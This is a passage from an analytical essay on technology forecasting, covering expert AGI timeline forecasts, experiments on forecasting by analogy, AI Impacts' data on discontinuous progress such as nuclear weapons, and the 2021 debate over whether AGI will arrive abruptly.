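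The experts' answers also seem hard to reconcile with one another. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate systems would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert expected eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. They apparently expected progress to slow soon after the end of the year, even though the simple trend had been at least as accurate as the forecasters in the earlier tournament.

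The panel's longest forecasts will take decades to check. One question concerned artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

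Choosing the forecasters with the best short-term records doesn't obviously narrow that range. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions and their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Individual forecasters also change their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks the dates that well-known forecasters have given for artificial general intelligence. Only one of them moved the date earlier during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 did so. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but a date that moves later one year and earlier the next depends heavily on the latest AI systems. Anyone using it to plan for the 2040s should expect it to move again.

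## Experiments on forecasting by analogy

Collections of old forecasts rarely record how the forecasters reasoned, so researchers can't use them to tell whether comparing a new technology with an earlier one improves a forecast. Researchers have tested analogies more directly, but they did so with strikes, takeovers and consumer electronics, where people have many similar cases to draw on.

### The parts of an analogical forecast

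An analogical forecast needs a past case, a claimed similarity between that case and the new one, and an outcome that the forecaster carries over to the new case. In Wells's forecast of when atomic energy would reach industry, the past case was radio, the similarity was that both had begun as laboratory effects, and the outcome was a twenty-year delay.

*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) follows the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong in defining a historical analogy as the inference that if two events agree in one respect, they may also agree in another. Because any two events agree in some respect, a forecaster needs a reason to think that the particular similarity is relevant to the outcome.

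In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) explained that an analogy depends on shared relations, which connect two or more objects, rather than shared attributes, which describe one. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but the analogy would be just as strong if the battery were square.

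Her main example compares an atom to the solar system. The Sun attracts the planets and is much heavier than they are, so they revolve around it, and the same goes for the nucleus and its electrons. The Sun is also hotter than the planets, but people don't conclude that the nucleus is hotter than the electrons. They carry over the difference in mass because it helps explain which body circles which, but not the difference in temperature, which doesn't help explain the orbits.

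Things that look similar can also work differently. Gentner and Smith (2012) give the example of a dishwasher and a clothes dryer, which look similar but have quite different mechanisms, whereas an electrical circuit and a plumbing system can share a causal structure. Someone who knows that a narrower pipe carries less water can correctly guess that a thinner wire carries less current, but someone who predicted a dishwasher's behaviour from a dryer's would wrongly expect the plates to tumble. A forecast predicts what certain causes will produce, so an analogy supports it only if the causes are similar.

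Even when two cases have similar causes at work, an analogy between them gives the forecaster only a possible inference. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, writes that people must check each inference against what they already know about the new case. For example, comparing the atom to the solar system suggests that electrons orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the sun. But by Maxwell's theory, an orbiting electron, unlike a planet, should radiate its energy away and fall in almost at once. Real electrons do not fall in, and physicists needed quantum mechanics to explain why.

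Surface similarity has some value for forecasting, because things that look alike in ordinary life often work alike. For example, an unfamiliar animal with feathers probably lays eggs. Surface similarity is less reliable for inventions, because engineers often achieve a familiar result with a new mechanism, as they did with flight.

### Which cases come to mind

People are better at judging analogies than at thinking of them. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) had people read a set of stories, then later gave them new stories and asked which of the earlier ones came to mind. People recalled stories that shared surface details with the new one much more often than stories that shared its structure. But when they compared the stories side by side, they rated the structural matches as sounder.

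Critics objected that memorising stories for a psychologist is not much like real life. In a later experiment, which Gentner describes, researchers asked people to write a persuasive analogy for a situation that matched the plot of a well-known film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the plot matched. Experts are better at recalling structural matches in their own field, but nobody has that expertise in a technology that does not exist yet.

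People also tend to recall unusual cases. *The least likely of times* (2005) reports three studies in which people asked to recall an example of an event gave examples as untypical as those given by people asked specifically for an untypical one. The first group then made more extreme forecasts than the second of how they would feel about a similar event in future. The studies were about feelings, but a forecaster who thinks of the Manhattan Project before any ordinary research programme may be making the same mistake.

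In *Seeing the past in the present*, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich (1981) showed that irrelevant reminders can change people's recommendations. He gave 42 political science students a description of an imaginary crisis in which a large totalitarian country threatened a small neighbour. In one version, refugees fled in railway boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during the Vietnam War. These details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but students who read the version that echoed the Second World War favoured stronger intervention than those who read the other.

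Gilovich found a similar effect among 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches. They rated imaginary players more highly when the descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. His samples were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The coaches' result is still worrying because judging players was their job.

### Leaders and the Vietnam War

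Politicians' public analogies may be poor evidence of how they think, because politicians may choose a policy before they choose an analogy for it. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) argues that leaders also use analogies to work out what is happening and what to do. Using declassified documents and interviews with senior officials, he studied the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam and concluded that three analogies could account for them.

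At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, but a larger war still followed. Officials concluded that they should resist aggression early. In Korea, American troops saved the South in 1950, but China joined the war after they advanced towards its border. Khong uses the comparison with Korea to explain both why President Johnson sent troops to Vietnam and why he limited the attacks on North Vietnam. George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred to compare Vietnam with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, and warned that the Americans might fare no better.

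Ball's analogy gave the best forecast, but his colleagues' objections were reasonable, since the United States was far stronger than France and was not trying to keep a colony. They had no tested method for deciding whether those differences mattered more than the similarities.

Khong's documents are better evidence than speeches because officials in private meetings weren't trying to persuade the public, although they may still have used history to win arguments with one another. His book covers only one failed war, so it can't show how often analogies lead to good decisions. Americans used nearly the same comparisons when they argued about Iraq in 1990 and 1991. Supporters of war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and opponents warned of another Vietnam.

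The historian Ernest May found in 1973 that policymakers tend to use the first comparison they think of without testing it. The public may not correct them. Blair and colleagues ran three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans, some of whom read that a president had justified a foreign policy with a historical analogy. On average, the analogy raised the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. Other reasoned justifications raised it by about as much. A misleading analogy might persuade people as well as a sound one.

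### Structured analogies in eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested whether a stricter procedure would make forecasts by analogy more accurate. They sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised so that few would recognise them. The conflicts included a country's threat to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam, a hostile takeover and a nurses' pay dispute. The experts chose from three to six possible outcomes for each conflict, and random choice would have been right 28% of the time.

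Some experts simply made a forecast. Others listed similar cases from the past, rated how similar each was on a scale from 0 to 10, and noted which of the possible outcomes it best matched. Green and Armstrong then took the outcome of the case with the highest rating as the forecast. The main results, which also appear in the published article, Green and Armstrong (2007), were as follows:

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
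|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 28% |
| Experts without structured analogies | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert thought of one case | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert thought of two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more cases, and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. If the method made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But accuracy ranged from 11 out of 12 forecasts correct for the dam to one out of 12 for the takeover, which was worse than guessing.

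People are most likely to remember the 60% figure, but it is the weakest. It rests on only 23 forecasts, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The experts were also not assigned to these groups at random, and those who can think of several similar disputes may know more about disputes.

The same problem affects the main comparison. Another 44 forecasts came from experts who tried the method but could not think of any analogies, and Green and Armstrong counted these with the unaided forecasts. If they are counted with the structured-analogies forecasts instead, experts who were asked for analogies got about 42% right, compared with about 33% for those never asked. I think this is the fairer estimate of what a client would gain by requesting structured analogies, and it is still a useful improvement.

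Experts with at least five years' experience in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest. Wise had similarly found little benefit from general expertise in old technology forecasts. Discussing the conflict with colleagues didn't help either, but knowing the past case at first hand seemed to. Forecasts based on the experience of the expert or someone close to them were right 49% of the time, compared with 37% for those based on second-hand accounts.

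The experts also made poor use of their own analogies. Twenty-two of their forecasts contradicted the analogies they had listed, and only 25% of those forecasts were correct. Applying the rule to the same lists would have produced correct forecasts 45% of the time. Kahneman's curriculum expert had made much the same mistake in his forecast for the textbook.

There is little other evidence. Green and Armstrong searched for earlier tests and found one in which people who recalled similar tasks made less optimistic estimates of when they would finish a computer assignment. In another, a formal method of forecasting from past sales promotions did no better than an expert buyer. In *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies*, Savio and Nikolopoulos (2009) later tested structured analogies on government policies with people of moderate expertise. Their samples were small, and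 they called for a further study with real experts.

### Sales of new electronics

Companies have to forecast the sales of a product before they have sold any, and often do so from the sales of an older one. A common tool is the Bass model, in which

new buyers in a year = (p + q × Y/m) × (m − Y)

where m is the number of people who will eventually buy, Y is the number who have already bought, p is the tendency to buy without regard to others, and q is the influence of earlier buyers. Suppose m is 100, p is 0.02 and q is 0.4. Two people buy in the first year. Once 50 have bought, the rate is (0.02 + 0.2) × 50 = 11 a year. The forecaster estimates m separately and borrows p and q from the older product.

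Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, tested forecasting by analogy on American sales data. They used 23 older products, such as fax machines and black-and-white televisions, to forecast sales of 21 newer ones, including digital cameras and smartphones. They measured each error as a percentage of the new product's average yearly sales.

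| How the forecasters chose p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| One older product, at random | 69% |
| The most similar older product | 65% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53% |
| Average of all 23 | 53% |
| The best single product, chosen with hindsight | 30% |

Forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly more accurate than those based on one picked at random. The right analogy would have cut the error to 30%, but the researchers had no way of finding it in advance. They measured similarity by 13 features, including whether a product was portable, whether people would replace it within five years, and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy it. Because they gave every feature equal weight, irrelevant ones may have outweighed the few that affected sales. Their method resembles the counting of shared features that Gentner had rejected as an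 account of analogy.

Averaging helped because the peculiarities of individual products partly cancelled out, and most of the benefit came from the first five or six products. But averaging could not remove an error that all the older products shared. The influence of earlier buyers (q) was much stronger for the newer products, perhaps because of the internet or because prices fell faster, and forecasters could not have learned this from products launched before the change. If p is 0.02, doubling q from 0.4 to 0.8 brings the peak of sales forward from about seven years after launch to four and a half.

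Real forecasts would probably be less accurate, since Goodwin and colleagues worked out the size of each market from sales made after launch. In a later review, *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting* (2014), they still recommended building such forecasts around formal models rather than unstructured judgement.

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether combining cases helps. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of using all 210 of their experts' analogies, and each was right only 39% or 40% of the time, compared with 46% for the single closest case. One possible reason is that the experts judged similarity from their knowledge of how disputes work, so their ratings were informative. Another is that errors in sales figures can cancel out when averaged, whereas the average of a strike and a settlement is not a possible outcome.

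### The procedure, applied to Concorde

In November 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. A forecaster at the time could have used a structured procedure like this:

1. State the question and the possible answers. Twenty years after it enters service, will supersonic flight be the normal way to make long journeys, a small premium service, or gone?
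2. List as many past cases as possible before judging how similar they are. Green and Armstrong suggest asking at least five experts.
3. Rate each case for causal likeness before looking at its outcome. Here the main features are that extra speed makes each journey more expensive, that cheaper and slower transport remains available, and that governments help to pay.
4. Record what happened in each case, and mark any case where it is too early to tell.
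5. Combine the cases by a rule chosen in advance.

The ratings below are illustrative:

| Past case | Likeness (0–10) | Reason for the rating | Outcome within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Atlantic liners, from 1907 | 8 | Speed took much more fuel; government loans; slower ships were cheaper | Premium service |
| Passenger airlines, from 1919 | 7 | High fares and subsidies; trains and ships were cheaper | Premium service |
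| Atlantic airships, from 1928 | 6 | High fares and few passengers, but unusual dangers | Gone |
| Jet airliners, from 1952 | 4 | Same industry, but jets also made each seat cheaper | Normal (by 1962) |
| Pony Express, from 1860 | 4 | Speed at a high price, but for letters | Gone |

A forecaster using Green and Armstrong's rule would pick the liners and predict a small premium service. Weighting each outcome by its ratings gives a small premium service 15 of 29 points (52%), disappearance 34% and normal use 14%. The jet airliner was the most recent case and looked most like Concorde, and a forecaster who considered only that case would have expected supersonic travel to take over.

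Airlines once held options on more than 70 Concordes, but only 14 entered airline service. Twenty years after the first passenger flights in 1976, British Airways and Air France were still running them as a small premium service. Anyone who makes such a table today already knows what happened to Concorde, so this outcome is no evidence that the method works. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, and they seldom notice that knowing it has affected their judgement.

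Hiding the outcomes during the third step is a sensible precaution against this, but Green and Armstrong did not test it, since their experts already knew the outcomes of their own cases. One person could write the descriptions and another could rate them with the outcomes removed. The ratings would still depend on engineering knowledge. A forecaster in 1962 would have had to work out that supersonic flight would use much more fuel per passenger before giving the jet airliner a low score.

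The fourth step is easy to neglect. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, by comparing it with Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

### Technologies without close precedents

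None of these experiments tested forecasts of a technology that nobody had yet built. The conflicts each had a short list of possible outcomes, and the electronics were about to go on sale, so the forecasters never had to judge whether a technology would work at all.

The conditions that most improved forecasts in the experiments are also the hardest to meet when forecasting a breakthrough. The best forecasts in Green and Armstrong's experiments came from people who knew several similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Even for ordinary disputes, experts asked for analogies gave none 44 times out of 141. In 1939 nobody had direct experience of turning a newly discovered nuclear reaction into a weapon, and forecasters could disagree about which other projects belonged in the same reference class.

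Judging whether two cases are causally alike also requires some knowledge of the mechanism, which forecasters often lack before a breakthrough. Wells could not tell whether releasing atomic energy would be more like developing radio or curing old age. After the discovery of fission, physicists could see that a bomb would require separating isotopes on an industrial scale. They could then at least look for earlier projects that had scaled up a difficult laboratory process. Analogies therefore become more useful as the technology gets closer, but by then forecasters also have better evidence of other kinds.

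The findings about error probably apply to technology forecasting better than the gains in accuracy do. People recalled surface matches too readily in studies of stories and films, and irrelevant similarities influenced both students of politics and football coaches. There is no obvious reason technology forecasters would be immune. The improvement in accuracy from 32% to 46% was for disputes with a handful of possible outcomes, so it does not show how many years an analogy would take off the error in a forecast of when fusion power will arrive.

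A proper test would be difficult to run. Green and Armstrong could disguise a nurses' strike, and they discarded the few responses in which an expert recognised the conflict, but almost anyone would recognise a disguised aeroplane or atomic bomb. The alternative is to use analogies to forecast technologies that do not yet exist, fixing the cases, the ratings and the rule for combining them in advance. Researchers would then have to wait to score the recorded forecasts, which could take decades for the technologies people most want to forecast.

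## Whether one abrupt breakthrough tells us to expect another

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. Five years later the Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. People who have this case in mind may expect other important technologies, and AI in particular, to arrive just as suddenly. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on how often technologies make such jumps and on what caused this one.

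### Counting jumps

Starting in 2015, AI Impacts spent several years collecting cases of sudden technological progress to help judge how likely a jump in AI might be. It measured each discontinuity in years of progress at the old rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, until a new invention took it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

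A jump had to be worth at least ten years to count at all, and the researchers called it large if it was worth at least 100. They called it robust if, in their judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, from bridge spans to book production:

| | 10 years or more | 100 years or more | 100 years or more, and robust |
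|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 12 (32%) |

One event can cause several jumps. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, broke the speed record for both passengers and military cargo. These are the ten events that caused large, robust jumps, with the largest figure for each:

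| Event | Measure | Years of progress | Multiple of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 5 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 6,800 | 2,400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 | 32 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 | 78 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of military cargo across the Atlantic | 500 | 35 |
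| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 | 6 |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 350 | 4 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 230 | 2.5 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | 2.7 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 130 | 1.9 |

Nuclear weapons come second in years, and first by a wide margin in how far they beat the previous record. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* starts the trend with gunpowder, which has about half the power of TNT, and ends it with hexanitrobenzene, the strongest chemical explosive before the bomb, at 1.85 times. Explosives had therefore improved by a factor of 3.7 in about 1,140 years, which means doubling every 605 years. Going from 1.85 to 4,500 takes 11.25 more doublings, and

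11.25 × 605 ≈ 6,800 years.

This figure relies heavily on assuming that explosives had been improving by a steady percentage. If they had instead been gaining the same amount every year, the jump would equal nearly four million years of progress. A very slow trend can also make a small advance look enormous. In 1569 the new spire of Beauvais Cathedral was about two metres taller than the tallest structure then standing, which counts as 138 years of progress because heights had hardly increased since antiquity. The researchers didn't consider that jump robust, but it is a reason to be careful with the larger numbers too.

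The share of trends with a jump is even harder to use. AI Impacts asked people on Facebook and Quora for examples of sudden progress, offered a reward for more, and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. It then chose the trends that seemed most likely to contain jumps and had available data. This is a sensible way to find jumps and learn what they have in common, but it overrepresents them in the sample. AI Impacts therefore treats the 32% as a rough upper limit for technological trends in general.

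### What the jumps have in common

Many of the jumps were in things that few people were trying hard to improve. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for everything else. The *Great Eastern* was several times larger than any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and the Germans built it mainly to frighten Parisians.

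Even the atomic bomb looks less abrupt when measured by the cost of its explosive power, which buyers might care about more. AI Impacts estimates that just after the war an additional bomb cost about $16,800 (in 2014 dollars) for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out the casing for a TNT bomb and the factories for the atomic bomb, but it doesn't suggest that explosive power suddenly became cheap in 1945.

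Some jumps in the Atlantic speed record were predictable, though not from the record alone. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but they could not break the record until one could fly the whole way, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Missiles made a larger jump. An unpowered missile must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all, so anyone who watched the range of rockets grow in the 1950s could have forecast the jump.

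A jump is also a reason to expect further rapid progress in the same trend. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends changed speed sharply, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the ceramic materials of the 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Explosives went from 4,500 times the power of TNT in 1945 to about five million times in 1960. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check, and there are clear exceptions. For example, after the Egyptians finished their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

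### Grace's argument about the bomb

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that a jump in explosives hardly makes a jump in AI more likely, and that people who think otherwise have confused two kinds of suddenness.

Yudkowsky compared AI to a nuclear pile, an early type of reactor that physicists built by stacking uranium and graphite. Adding uranium has little effect until the pile reaches a critical size, and then the reaction grows much faster than people can stack bricks. An AI system might similarly improve slowly until it is good enough to improve itself, and then improve much faster. The comparison is about how a single pile behaves, so it would work equally well if nuclear weapons had taken 200 years to develop. Grace warns that people may vaguely remember that AI is like the bomb and that the bomb arrived abruptly, and wrongly conclude that AI will too.

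Grace explains the jump in explosives by the difference between chemical and nuclear energy. Older explosives also involve chain reactions, but chemical ones. Chemical energy involves the electrons around atoms, while nuclear energy comes from their nuclei and is millions of times greater, and there happens to be no energy source in between. She sees no obvious equivalent of this gap in AI.

The need for a critical mass can account for only a tiny part of the jump. A piece of uranium that is too small doesn't explode at all, so nobody could start with a feeble nuclear weapon and improve it gradually. But nobody knew that fission existed until December 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb. Even if weapons had grown steadily stronger over that whole period, explosives would have gained about 1,000 years' worth of progress every year.

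This convincingly explains the 6,800 years, but a government may care about how much warning it gets. If weak nuclear weapons had appeared in 1940 and become stronger each year, every country would have had several years of public warning. The critical mass helped to remove that warning, even though it added little to the size of the jump.

In 2020 Grace listed four features that might have contributed to the jump: a new physical phenomenon, enormous spending, the late discovery that a bomb was possible, and the threshold. One case isn't enough to separate their effects. Her claim that AI has no equivalent of the energy gap is a judgement about AI, and the history of explosives can't support or refute it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is suitably cautious. It starts from a low chance of a jump in any technology and finds the arguments that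 artificial general intelligence (AGI) is different unconvincing, "but not decisively so".

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the bias in AI Impacts' sample by starting from a list made without jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read mostly the Wikipedia article on each, and judged whether it had ever made a sudden advance. He decided that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the list), including those in aviation, nuclear technology, printing, radar and the transistor.

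Sempere guessed that about a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. He also measured how long each technology had existed before its big jump, counting from 1750 for the older ones and leaving out printing. The average was 88 years, which implies about a 1% chance per year for a technology that jumps at all. For AI, he raised the chance of a large, robust jump to 30%, at perhaps 2% a year, but said he had no principled method for this adjustment.

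Several people objected to Sempere's coding. He counted the growth of the petroleum industry after 1850, but hardly anyone had been trying to increase petroleum use, so a surge was unsurprising once there was a good use for it. Radar improved quickly during the Second World War because governments spent heavily on it. The type of transistor he had in mind was at first slower and less reliable than the older type, and the cost of computing kept falling at much the same rate when the new type appeared.

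A commenter from AI Impacts could check part of Sempere's list of 50 technologies because the organisation had already studied eight of them. Sempere had marked seven of those eight as plausibly having big jumps, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the seven, all large and robust. That rate of 43% is a little higher than Sempere's guess of a third, and would raise his estimate from four technologies to five. Seven cases are too few to settle the matter, but two people started from different data and both arrived near 10%, so that figure is probably not wildly wrong.

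Another reader thought the exercise was pointless because historians with enough hindsight and enough variables can make almost anything look continuous. The reader asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous "from the perspective of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs". This is a good question for anyone preparing for a technology that others are developing. Sempere replied that he had not looked for excuses to call things continuous, and that if he had done so by accident, the true rate would be higher than 24%.

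They also disagreed about whether GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was a jump. It was ten times the size of the largest model before it, which was only a few months old. But it predicted text about as accurately as researchers expected from a model of that size. A reader who called this continuous progress said any jump was in how much OpenAI was willing to spend.

### A message to the year 1800

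In the autumn of 2021 a group of researchers argued for several days about whether AI would improve gradually. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who published the transcript with Ngo and colleagues, held that new technologies first appear as poor prototypes, like the Wrights' aeroplane, and need much more work before they affect the world. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, agreed that the first AGI would be worse than later ones. But he saw no law of nature that would make it unimpressive, since physics does not depend on what people find important.

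Bensinger imagined an alien telling him in 1800 that totally new physics would one day let people build bombs that can destroy a city. He asked how likely it is that the first such bomb would also ignite the atmosphere or destroy the Earth in some other way. He thought it would be a mistake for a forecaster to call this very unlikely just because no past invention had done anything like it. The bomb's power would depend on physics that nobody in 1800 had studied, so the past sizes of boats and buildings would be "a negligible input".

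Bensinger made a similar point about who would build the bomb. He argued that a lone inventor building one in a basement sounds absurd mostly because the idea of a city-destroying bomb does, and the alien has already confirmed that idea. Facts about uranium made the real bomb a job for governments, but if those facts had been different, one scientist could have built it in secret, as Andrew Wiles spent seven years secretly proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

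Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the history of inventions still deserved some weight. If only one out of 20 technologies had an immediate, enormous effect, then somebody in 1800 who knows nothing else should give the Earth-destroying bomb about a 5% chance, and revise that figure after learning more about how the bomb works. Shah admitted that he could not say why such effects are rare. But if they are rare in many unrelated fields, there is probably some reason, and it will probably continue to apply.

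His example was a randomly chosen claim that a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing about Alice should put the probability below 10%, because few people own fake skeletons. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise the estimate a little, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot. Bensinger gave a contrasting example, in which a customer in a bookshop uses the wrong base rate by worrying that they won't find a book because most shops don't sell books. The two examples are compatible and differ only in how much the forecaster already knows.

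### The Sun as an anchor in 1800

Bensinger reasoned about AGI from the example of human beings, who do biochemistry and particle physics although nothing in their evolution prepared them for either. He did not think of AGI as mysterious new physics. For the bomb, he said, the equivalent of the human example would be the alien mentioning processes like those in the Sun.

Shah replied that this would help only if people in 1800 knew the Sun was not an ordinary fire. If they thought it was, they would expect somebody to build larger and larger ordinary bombs until one could destroy a city, and have no reason to expect anything stranger. This is a fair criticism. A Sun made of burning coal would last about 5,000 years, but nobody in 1800 had measured how much heat the Sun gives off, and people who took the age of the world from the Bible would have seen little conflict anyway. The Sun became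 a good anchor only after the later dispute about its age. Shah similarly saw no reason to think the human brain was different in kind from the neural networks of 2021.

Readers of the transcript later argued over what people in 1800 could have worked out. One thought people then could have shown that the bomb would probably not destroy the Earth, because volcanoes erupt and meteors strike without setting off a spreading reaction, even though the ground contains many materials in many concentrations. By the same reasoning, the bomb would probably be hard to make and so require a large organisation, because the easy combinations would already have occurred in nature.

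Another reader answered that nothing observed by 1800 ruled out a universe in which any nuclear explosion ignites its surroundings. This seems right, because a nuclear explosion reaches tens of millions of degrees, far hotter than any volcano, so the Earth's survival after eruptions was weak evidence about what a nuclear explosion would do. As the blog post *Don't Worry* puts it, "the natural state is not a reliable indicator of the technical state". Frisch missed this point in 1939 when he reasoned from uranium ore.

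The first reader then said that people in 1800 did have the necessary information, because they could see the colours that metals give to a flame, and a sufficiently intelligent observer could have worked out quantum mechanics from such clues. But if "could have known" covers everything a perfect reasoner might infer, the question is no longer about human forecasters. An ordinary natural philosopher in 1800 had no concept of an atomic nucleus and could have said almost nothing about the bomb's power.

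### What Ngo thought history could teach

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that facts about AI should count for more than old inventions, but thought Bensinger gave history too little credit. He listed three things that it might reveal:

- similarities between fields, since the laws of statistics, for example, apply to many of them;
- how much effort and insight people usually need, since if great leaps of insight are rare, a route to AGI that needs none is more likely than one that does;
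- the mistakes people usually make, such as exaggerating how different a new technology is from older ones.

Bensinger replied that none of this would help anyone in 1800 estimate the bomb's power, and that even rough physics would be more useful. Someone might know that an easy route to the bomb was more likely than a hard one without knowing how large the explosion would be by either route.

Bensinger was right about power, but Ngo's list is more useful for forecasting cost, dates and who is likely to succeed, because the effort that earlier projects took is evidence about all three. The history of large industrial projects might have improved the MAUD Committee's estimate of cost, though not its estimate of energy. The 1800 example favours Bensinger partly because he chose a question about power.

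### How a detail changes the estimate

Shah's method is easier to judge with some invented numbers. Out of 20 past technologies, suppose that one was abrupt, so the starting estimate, or prior, is 5%. Suppose also that some detail, such as "totally new physics", is always present in abrupt cases and is present in 1 in 19 of the others. Two of the 20 technologies then have the detail, and one of those two was abrupt. A forecaster who learns that a new technology has it should therefore raise the estimate to

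(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1/19) = 0.05 / 0.10 = 50%.

One fact has raised the chance from 5% to 50%. The result depends on how rare the detail is among ordinary technologies, as well as on the prior. The last column uses Sempere's 24%:

| Ordinary technologies with the detail | Estimate from a 5% prior | Estimate from a 24% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 19 | 50% | 86% |
| 5 in 19 | 17% | 55% |
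| All 19 | 5% | 24% |

Forecasters can easily misjudge how rare new physics is, because many inventions involve it on a generous definition and hardly any do on a strict one. Abrupt cases also don't always involve new physics. Of Grace's ten events, only nuclear weapons and the ceramic superconductor followed closely from surprising basic science. If new physics is present in 2 in 10 abrupt cases and still in 1 in 19 others, finding it raises the estimated chance of an abrupt breakthrough from 5% to only 17%. And people considered new physics relevant largely because of the bomb, so the bomb isn't independent evidence that it matters.

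The forecaster must also judge how likely the new technology is to have the detail. With the original numbers, a technology without it has no chance of being abrupt, so somebody who is half sure that the new one has it should put the chance of abruptness at 25%. Somebody who thinks there is a 10% chance that it has the detail should put the chance of abruptness at 5%, the same as their starting estimate.

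Shah and Bensinger disagreed mainly at this step. Shah said most of the dispute depended on whether AGI involves anything like totally new physics, and he guessed that it does not. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence was different in kind from what the neural networks of the time were doing. People who agree on the history and the arithmetic can therefore still give very different answers.

Sempere objected that his 24% was much higher than the 5% people kept mentioning. Shah replied that 24% was a reasonable estimate for a big jump at *some* time in a field's history, but they had been discussing an even bigger jump at one particular moment, when AI reaches roughly human ability. The two estimates may be closer than they seem, because Sempere gave AI a 30% chance of ever having a large jump and, if it does, a 2% chance each year, which works out to about 5.5% in a given decade.

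### Choosing a reference class to suit the argument

Christiano argued for continuity mainly because he expected future progress in a field to resemble past progress. Batteries, solar panels, microscopes and computers improve a little in most years. Anyone who thinks this reasoning is worthless should be surprised by that every year, and Yudkowsky evidently was not. Christiano added that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that when the rewards are large, many people are already looking. He therefore thought a small group was unlikely to find a transformative idea that took little work to develop.

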